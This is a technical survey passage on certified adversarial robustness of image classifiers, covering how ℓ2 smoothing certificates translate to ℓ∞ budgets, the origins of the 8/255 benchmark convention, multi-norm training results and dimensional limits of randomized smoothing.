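| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
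| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

On ImageNet, the certified accuracy of 12% that Cohen and colleagues reported at an ℓ2 radius of 3 falls just short of covering 2/255.

Much of the covering ball consists of perturbations the attacker cannot make. The ball has to reach the corners of the attacker's cube, where every pixel changes by ε, and because it is round, it extends equally far in every other direction. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 1.74 includes perturbations that turn three of the 3,072 brightness values from black to white. On ImageNet, a radius of 12.17 allows the same for 148 values. An attacker limited to 8/255 per pixel cannot make these changes, yet the certificate fails if any of them would alter the answer. The ball's volume exceeds the cube's by a factor of about 2.07 per dimension, or about 966 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10.

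*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh et al., 2024) uses the same conversion and notes that a large family of noise distributions cannot avoid the √d loss.

The same effect occurs outside smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that rejects an input if its margin is so small that an attack within the budget could have produced it. Zhang and colleagues designed it for ℓ2 and then tried an ℓ∞ version on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ version caught nearly every attack, but it also rejected 80% of clean images at a budget of 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. They attribute the false alarms to the geometry of the norms, and the conversion table supports this explanation. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 corresponds to a large ℓ2 radius, 0.43, and their ℓ2 detector already rejected 93.6% of clean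 images at 0.5.

### How a mismatch creates false security

Cullen and colleagues use this conversion as part of their argument against equating certificates with security. The defender has to rule out every perturbation that would work, because an attacker needs only one. If the defender certifies in ℓ2 and the attacker uses ℓ∞, a perturbation whose ℓ∞ norm is much smaller than the certified radius may succeed. The reported radius then gives an "unfounded sense of security". Rotating an image can also produce a perturbation that has a large ℓp norm but is easy to make and hard to notice.

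They add that a radius of 2 means little by itself, even in a known norm. Depending on the dataset, all the other clean pictures might lie within that distance of a given picture, or none might. They recommend certifying for the threat model of interest and also judging certificates by how many kinds of attack they cover. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. They have no direct measurements to support this prediction, but their point about norms doesn't depend on it.

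The theorem shows only that smaller perturbations may succeed in another norm. Whether they do depends on the network, but experiments show that they often do. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks of size 12. The successful ℓ1 attacks show that the network is vulnerable in that norm, not just that its robustness is unproven. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports the same pattern for ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. Their worst accuracy across several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy.

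### An ℓ2 certificate against an ℓ∞ attacker in network security

Inputs in intrusion detection have far fewer dimensions than images. A detector classifies a summary of a network connection as normal or as some type of attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) fine-tuned the language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B to do this from a text version of each record.

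A remote attacker can set some features directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not others, such as the server's replies. Li therefore added Gaussian noise only to the features the attacker can set directly, which number 14, 25 and 27 in the three datasets. The resulting ℓ2 certificate covers changes to those features alone. The threat model, taken from a companion paper, uses the ℓ∞ norm and allows each of those features to change by up to ε = 0.05 on a normalized scale.

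On the dataset with 14 controllable features, a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.05√14 = 0.187 to cover the attacker's ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Li also reports certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, which is the same number as the attacker's budget but covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.01.

The table compares certified accuracy at the two radii.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B, at 0.05 | LLaMA3-8B, at the radius needed | Qwen3-8B, at 0.05 | Qwen3-8B, at the radius needed |
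|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% |

The ℓ2 certificate thus covers the ℓ∞ budget for a good share of the records, but Li warns against calling this full coverage. The test sets had only 120 to 168 records each and were nearly balanced between classes, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. The RT-IoT2022 results also required extra training on noisy records. With the default training, certified accuracy at the required radius was below 4% for both models.

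The companion threat model also includes budgets of 0.15 and 0.30. With the settings in the table (σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies), no radius can exceed about 0.46, even if every vote agrees. Covering a budget of 0.15 requires a radius of at least 0.56, so these settings cannot cover it for any record. More noise would raise the maximum radius.

The conversion is practical here because √14 is only 3.7, compared with 388 for an ImageNet picture. Leaving out features that the attacker cannot set directly also keeps the multiplier down. HIKARI-2021 has 82 features, and covering all of them would multiply the budget by 9.1 instead of 5. However, leaving features out means the certificate doesn't cover some that an attacker can influence indirectly, such as the overall timing of a connection. If the attacker can change those enough to matter, the guarantee no longer applies.

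### Protecting against several norms at once

A defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use can set a budget for each and require the prediction to stay the same throughout the union of the balls. If one ball contains all the others, this reduces to the single-norm problem. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, neither ball contains the other when ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 8/255, this range runs from about 0.03 to 96.4 and includes the usual ℓ1 budget of 12.

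Certificates in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together also guarantee something in ℓ2. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, work out how much. The shortest perturbation that escapes both balls moves one pixel by ε∞ and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the others. Its ℓ2 length is

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1)),

or 0.218 for budgets of 8/255 and 12 on CIFAR-10. That is less than half the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

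The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is much larger for a linear classifier. If its weights are a and its score is g, the two certificates imply that ‖a‖∞ ≤ g/ε₁ and ‖a‖₁ ≤ g/ε∞. Since the sum of squared weights is at most ‖a‖∞ · ‖a‖₁, the ℓ2 radius g/‖a‖₂ is at least √(ε₁ε∞), or 0.614 with the same budgets. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels. A flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every line segment between them, so the safe region is larger than their union.

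Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are linear within small regions of the input space. Croce and Hein trained such networks to enlarge the linear region around each training image, so that the stronger bound could apply there. These were the first networks with useful provable guarantees in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at the same time. In their 2021 paper, they concede that the approach works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

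Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, use a method that carries ranges through the network. Starting from the range of values that each pixel may take, it computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, and certifies the picture if the correct class must come out on top. They train on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together and push the network's margins under the two norms toward each other. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracies were as follows:

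| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Both, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Both, by fine-tuning the ℓ∞ network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

*S2O* (2026), a recent paper on training against attacks in several norms, points out that the last column can never exceed the lowest of the three before it. The zeros for the ℓ2 network are expected from the inequalities. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only 2.3/255, so certifying 8/255 would require some further property of the network.

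How much a network loses by protecting against several norms depends on the baseline. Compared with the ℓ∞ network, the network trained on both norms from scratch lost about two points each of clean and ℓ∞ accuracy, while the combined figure rose from 3.5% to 26.3%. Compared with the ℓ2 network, it lost 29 points of clean accuracy and half the ℓ2 certificates. A defender who is confident that the threat is ℓ2 would give up a lot for the wider guarantee.

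Jiang and colleagues also raised combined certified accuracy from 38.5% to 70.5% on MNIST and from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The best result on TinyImageNet came from training half of each batch on ℓ2 perturbations and half on ℓ∞, without aligning the margins. Training for both norms helped against some changes that no ℓp ball describes well. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy under small rotations, shears and changes of scale, contrast and brightness rose from 28.1% for the ℓ∞ network to as much as 34.9%.

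Protecting a network against several norms is much easier if no proof is required. Croce and Hein fine-tuned their ℓ∞-trained network for three passes through the data, alternating between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy under the worst of the three types of attack rose from 7.7% to 42.2%, while clean accuracy fell by one point and ℓ∞ accuracy by about four. Each pass took 160 seconds, compared with 466 seconds for a method that runs all three attacks on every picture and also reaches 42.2%.

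In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) use randomized smoothing to certify each image twice, once with Gaussian noise and once with uniform noise. If both smoothed classifiers predict the same class, they report the larger of the two radii in each norm. If only one abstains, they use the other's result, and if the two predict different classes, the combined classifier abstains.

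The score is the average certified radius over the test set, with misclassified pictures counting as zero. With one CIFAR-10 network, adding the uniform vote raised the average ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the ℓ2 average at 0.742. The gain is modest because a Gaussian certificate already applies to ℓ1 without extra sampling. Adding the uniform vote requires a second round of sampling for every picture.

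Taking the larger radius also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the uniform vote has a larger certified ℓ1 radius than the Gaussian vote. Between the two radii, an attacker may be able to change the Gaussian vote but not the uniform vote, which makes the combined classifier abstain. If the vote shares are exact, the classifier still cannot return a wrong class there.

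## Why is the infinity norm so common for image classifiers?

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 robust models from RobustBench's public leaderboards, 166 from leaderboards with an ℓ∞ threat model and 20 from one with an ℓ2 threat model. There are good arguments for measuring a change to an image by the largest change to any pixel, but they provide much less support for the budget of 8/255 that nearly everyone uses on CIFAR-10.

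### A separate limit for each pixel

An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε, whatever happens to the others. Since pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the altered value x′ᵢ of pixel i can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a pixel at 0.50 may end up between 0.469 and 0.531, and a nearly black pixel at 0.01 between 0 and 0.041.

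These limits are easy to enforce. If an attack program overshoots, it clips each value to its own range, and the result is the nearest allowed picture. Other norms limit the pixels' combined change. To enforce an ℓ1 budget exactly, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shrinks all the absolute changes by the same amount, clips them to the valid range, and searches for the amount that meets the budget. This is also fast, so clipping is only a small advantage. A bigger one is that an ℓ∞ ball is already a set of pixel ranges, the starting point for the range-based certification used by Jiang and colleagues.

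Another reason is the limited precision of image files. An 8-bit file stores each brightness value as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to react to a perturbation if every pixel changes by less than the precision of the sensor or the file. This condition limits the largest change to any one pixel, so the ℓ∞ norm expresses it directly. The ℓ1 norm can be large even when every change is this small. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by just under half a level gives an ℓ1 norm of about 295, yet rounding to the nearest level erases the whole perturbation.

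The precision argument only applies to budgets below about one level. A budget of 8/255 permits changes of eight levels, which an image file preserves. Precision is therefore a reason to choose the norm, but the budget needs a separate justification.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that attacking a network within an ℓ∞ budget costs almost nothing. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that follows from the dual-norm bound on the loss. If J(x) is the network's loss at the picture x, the perturbation is

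δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)),

where the gradient ∇J(x) lists the slope of the loss in each pixel. To a first approximation, this raises the loss by ε‖∇J(x)‖₁, the most that the budget allows. The attack needs one gradient, which the standard training software already computes. For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation. In one of the first tests, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25.

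If the average absolute slope is m and the picture has d pixel values, the loss rises by εmd. For an ImageNet picture with d = 150,528, m = 0.001 and ε = 1/255, each pixel value adds only about 0.000004 to the loss, but together they add 0.59. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If all the slopes were equally steep, changes with random signs would typically change the loss by about 0.0015, which is 388 times less.

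Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM images reduced an MNIST network's errors on such images far more than training on random changes of the same size. With ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Training the same kind of network on FGSM images lowered the error to 17.9%, while training it on images with random changes of ±0.25 lowered it only to 86.2%.

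The strong growth with d is specific to ℓ∞. With equal slopes, the effect of the best first-order attack grows only with √d under a fixed ℓ2 budget, and not at all under ℓ1. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the ℓ2 version of the one-step attack, which divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm instead of taking the sign of each entry. So ℓ2 also has a fast one-step attack, and the ℓ∞ version stands out mainly for its simplicity.

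FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear approximation of a deep network, which may not be the worst for the network itself. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are exactly linear within small regions. The original picture and the FGSM picture lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The survey also reports that FGSM caused 63% to 69% error on ImageNet for every budget between 2 and 32 levels. If the linear approximation held across that range, a sixteenfold increase in the budget should have changed the error more.

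Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball around the picture.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip every pixel back to its allowed range.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat.

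On one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. FGSM, a one-step attack, made the network look about ten percentage points more robust than PGD did. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for individual images and found that nearly all runs ended at a similar loss. This suggested that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation that gradients can find. PGD works in other norms too, but most early experience with it came from ℓ∞.

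### How 8/255 became the convention

The first budgets varied with the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST. They reasoned that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and people can still read the altered digits. In their ImageNet demonstration, ε was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is one 8-bit level.

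Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They called the ℓ∞ ball a "natural notion" of perturbation and said that fuller notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for research. They trained networks on images perturbed by PGD attacks, which is called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

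They also published their networks and invited others to attack them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that testing new ℓ∞ attacks on these networks, and on those of one other group, became common practice. To get comparable results, attack designers had to use the same norm and budget.

RobustBench then set the perturbation budgets for its leaderboards at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from the literature, on the understanding that no perturbation within these budgets should change an image's true class.

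Much of the convention seems to have been habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 measured perturbations with ℓp norms. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

A shared budget is useful even if its origin is partly arbitrary, because researchers can't rank two networks tested against attacks of different sizes. The convention still holds in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) uses 8/255 for all attacks unless stated otherwise. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

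### Where RobustBench stands in 2026

RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The leaderboard excludes classifiers with random components, including those that use randomized smoothing, because randomness can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. Its scores therefore cannot be used to compare smoothed classifiers with others.

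Bunzel's figures describe the leaderboards as of July 2026. The last column shows the average clean accuracy lost by the models on each leaderboard, compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture.

| Leaderboard | Models | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of that model | Average loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.6 |
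| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 |

The losses are approximate because Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models. Bunzel attributes the smaller loss under ℓ2 to the budget, since an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the smaller loss doesn't show that ℓ2 robustness is easier in general.

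The best score on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose from 66.6% in 2021 to 75.3%, but the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a reason to expect slow progress. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results, and the curves level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

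### Does 8/255 preserve the true class?

To find out why the curves level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this test, 727 were invalid.

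In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another class. In the rest, people could no longer make out any clear object. If people correctly classified every picture that the network got right, their average accuracy under these attacks would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The study was small, and its participants knew the project well. It also used attacks on a highly robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such attacks are more likely to fool people. Still, the result contradicts the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't change the true class. For about 7% of the test set, a network that keeps its answer throughout the ball will assign the original class to a picture that people no longer place in it, and a certificate at 8/255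 would guarantee this mistake. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### Equal distances can look very different

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so it is the same whether that change affects one pixel or all of them, and whether or not the altered pixels form a visible pattern. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of rose hips with four perturbations, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. Random noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth perturbation turns the photograph into an image of a different class.

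No choice of ε can handle this case, because any ball large enough to include the blur also includes the perturbation that changes the class. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that a small ℓp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives a simple example of each failure: the slight rotation that Cullen and colleagues also mention, and the removal of a few important edges, which can change what people see even when the ℓp distance is small.

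Experiments with human observers also support this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports a behavioural study in which no ℓp norm, for any p from 0 to infinity, fitted human perception. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people saw up to 20 altered versions of a picture and picked the five closest to the original. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from a ranking by ℓ1 distance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of attacked images to help researchers look for a better measure, and tested fifteen candidates.

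One alternative is to compare how a neural network represents the two pictures internally. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested one such distance, LPIPS, on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, and found that it correlated closely with how easily people noticed the perturbation (r = 0.94). But the 2019 behavioural study found that distances based on a deep network did not fit human perception, so the evidence on these measures is mixed. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that an attacker can fool the network that computes the distance, a weakness that ℓ∞ does not have.

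They therefore propose a measure that needs no second network. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the picture's true class. For an unsafe direction u of length 1, let r(u) be the distance at which the class changes. The threat of a perturbation δ is

max over all unsafe u of max(uᵀδ, 0) / r(u).

Suppose a two-pixel image has only one unsafe direction, (1, 0), and its class changes at a distance of 0.4 in that direction. The perturbation (0.2, 0) covers half that distance, so its threat is 0.5. The perturbation (0, 0.2) has the same ℓ∞ norm but a threat of zero.

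Nobody knows the true unsafe directions of a real picture, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training pictures of other classes. On ImageNet, the perturbations with low threat under their measure included strong noise, blur and compression, while those that changed the class had high threat. The set of low-threat perturbations is convex, so they could adapt AutoAttack to it. However, if the training pictures contain nothing in some dangerous direction, a harmful perturbation can be rated as low-threat.

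### Rotations, patches and physical changes

Some attacks don't fit in any useful ℓ∞ ball. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes values along the edge from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ distance. Small rotations do the same. Raising the budget to include these attacks would make the threat model meaningless. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

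A patch attack replaces part of an image with anything the attacker chooses. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 5% of an ImageNet image and contains 7,500 brightness values, each of which may change completely. The perturbation can therefore have an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 87. Neither an ℓ∞ certificate at 4/255 nor an ℓ2 certificate at any radius that smoothing has reached on ImageNet covers a perturbation this large.

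Attackers in the physical world usually cannot set pixel values. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes one region strongly, and then the distance, viewing angle and lighting affect every pixel the camera records. The argument from 8-bit storage does not apply here, because the attacker changes the scene before the camera converts it into levels.

### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

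An attacker with an ℓ1 budget may change a few pixels by a large amount. Such perturbations lie outside a small ℓ∞ ball, which suggests that an ℓ∞ test would miss them. In an October 2026 study, Shirian and colleagues examined how much ℓ1 attacks depend on these large changes. They kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed and lowered a cap on the change to any single pixel step by step.

They ran three attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, with ℓ1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under a cap of 32/255 or lower, with a median of 97%. The largest change to a pixel typically fell by 80%, and the attack spread the perturbation over nearly three times as many pixels. For example, one attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 96.0% of pictures without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255.

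The attack has to enforce the cap throughout its search. Clipping a finished perturbation instead leaves part of the perturbation budget unused, and it lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with enforcing the cap from the start.

In 11 of the 18 combinations, the lowest cap that preserved the attack was 8/255 or less. These perturbations lie inside the standard CIFAR-10 ball, so for ordinary networks an ℓ∞ test at 8/255 exposes much of the same weakness. This isn't true of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. If such a network withstands every change of up to 8/255 to a picture, any successful ℓ1 attack on that picture must change some pixel by more than that. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network, for example, was far weaker against ℓ1 than ℓ∞ attacks. Shirian and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks varied much more in how they responded to the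 cap.

### The case for keeping ℓ∞

Defenders of the norm mostly accept these objections. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that changes its answer because of differences nobody can see has something wrong with it, whether or not a real attacker would exploit them. A network that is robust to these changes may still fail against rotations or stickers, and RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions such as noise and blur.

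This defence is sound for small budgets, since hardly anyone would argue that a change of one or two levels alters the true class. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that complete robustness would be wrong for some pictures, so a perfect score is undesirable there.

The infinity norm is also precise, which matters even more for certificates than for attacks. The bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 defines the same set of pictures for everyone, and a program can quickly check whether a picture belongs to it. A learned perceptual distance changes with the network that computes it.

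The RobustBench website also justifies research on ℓp robustness by its uses elsewhere, including transfer learning, interpretability and robustness to unforeseen perturbations. These are reasons to study ℓp robustness in general, and they don't favour ℓ∞ over ℓ2.

### When another threat model fits better

An ℓ∞ budget fits an attacker who edits the digital file and can alter every pixel but must keep each change faint. An ℓ2 budget fits better if the limit applies to the perturbation's total energy, as with interference from a transmitter of limited power. The attacker can then concentrate the energy on some pixels, which the per-pixel limit in ℓ∞ prevents.

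An ℓ2 limit can also describe faint noise, but it is uncertain how large that limit can safely be. In a pilot experiment in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), perturbations of ℓ2 length 5 were too weak for people to notice. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study in which small ℓ2 perturbations changed how people classified ImageNet pictures.

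The ℓ1 norm suits an attacker who can make large changes to a few pixels, for example by adding specks or imitating faulty sensor elements. But it doesn't force the changes to be sparse, as the experiments with caps show. If the attacker is really limited by the number of pixels altered, the threat model should use that count directly. If isolated bright dots would reveal the attack, it should combine an ℓ1 budget with a cap per pixel.

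For stickers and other objects placed in the scene, a patch model limits the patch's size but allows any content at any position. A 50-by-50 patch has 30,625 possible positions in an ImageNet image, and a certificate has to cover all of them. Rotations and lighting changes need limits on the angle or brightness instead of a norm on pixels. An attacker can then adjust only a few quantities, compared with 150,528 pixel values under an ℓ∞ model on ImageNet.

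## Can noise-based smoothing certify an infinity-norm threat on real images?

Randomized smoothing can certify small ℓ∞ budgets on photographs, around 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on ImageNet, but it does poorly at the usual benchmark budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. This is partly because it uses a finite number of noisy copies of each image, but more because of a mathematical limit on any certificate that uses only the votes of those copies.

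### The most that 100,000 noisy copies can certify

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, and dividing that radius by √d gives the ℓ∞ budget it covers. With 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, which Yang and colleagues also used, even a unanimous vote certifies an ℓ2 radius of at most about 3.81σ.

| Noise level σ | Largest ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ budget, CIFAR-10 | Largest ℓ∞ budget, ImageNet |
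|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 | 0.6/255 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 8.8/255 | 1.3/255 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 17.5/255 | 2.5/255 |

Few images come near these ceilings. With p_A = 0.9, the radius is a third as large. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 requires that at most 10 of the 100,000 copies get a different class. With σ = 1, a lower bound of 96% on the vote share is enough, but the noise's standard deviation then equals the full range from black to white. On ImageNet, certifying 4/255 requires σ of at least 1.6 even if the vote is unanimous.

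Increasing the number of noisy copies of each image from 100,000 to a million raises the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ and takes ten times as long. Doubling the 3.81σ ceiling would take more than 500 trillion copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* gives ℓ2 results for ordinary Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5, which convert as follows:

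| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ budget, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy | ℓ∞ budget, ImageNet | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63.4% | 0 | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 51.8% | 0.16/255 | 52.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 41.4% | 0.33/255 | 45.4% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 21.8% | 0.66/255 | 34.6% |

Better training improves these figures a great deal. In 2019, Salman and co-authors trained the base classifier on adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier and converted the ℓ2 radius in the same way. Using additional training images, they certified about 68% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with about 86% clean accuracy. So smoothing works well at that budget, but it runs into difficulty with larger budgets or larger images.

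### Why the radius shrinks like 1/√d

Switching to another noise distribution does not avoid the division by √d if the noise is independent across pixels with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A short argument shows this with a base classifier that uses only the picture's average brightness.

1. The attacker adds ε to every pixel, which is within the ℓ∞ budget. The average brightness rises by ε.
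2. The noise largely cancels in the average. Its standard deviation there is only s = σ/√d.
3. Let the base classifier answer A whenever a copy's average is less than t above the average of the clean picture. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, the noise pushes the average up by t or more with probability at most s²/(s² + t²). If t = s√(p_A/(1 − p_A)), class A therefore gets at least a share p_A of the votes.
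4. After the attack, the averages centre on a point ε higher. By the same inequality, A gets less than half the votes once ε exceeds t + s.

A certificate that knows only p_A has to hold for this classifier too, so its ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed

(σ/√d) · (1 + √(p_A/(1 − p_A))).

With p_A = 0.9, the bound is 4σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, these are 4.6/255 and 1.5/255. A different noise distribution could therefore improve the radius by at most a factor of about three, and this factor doesn't grow with the number of pixels. The bound becomes much looser when the vote is nearly unanimous.

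The attack succeeds because the attacker's small changes all point the same way and add up, while the noise in different pixels cancels out. A real network doesn't classify photographs by average brightness, but no one can tell that from the vote share alone.

### What the limiting theorems assume

Several groups proved versions of this limit in 2020, under different assumptions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) covers a large class of noise distributions in which each pixel's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. For ℓp attackers with p > 2, the largest certifiable radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞.

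In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence and ask how strong the noise has to be. They suppose that a noise distribution protects every base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than δ in vote share. Shifting the noise by any such change must then alter the probability of any set of outcomes by at most δ.

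From this they derive a lower bound on the noise. Averaged over the pixels, its variance must be at least

ε²d(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

Their proof also begins with Chebyshev's inequality in a single direction. They then find at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which the attacker can move far, and use Pythagoras's theorem to add up the noise needed in each. A second theorem shows that the variance must grow in proportion to d on at least 99% of the pixels, so a designer cannot confine the heavy noise to a few unimportant ones.

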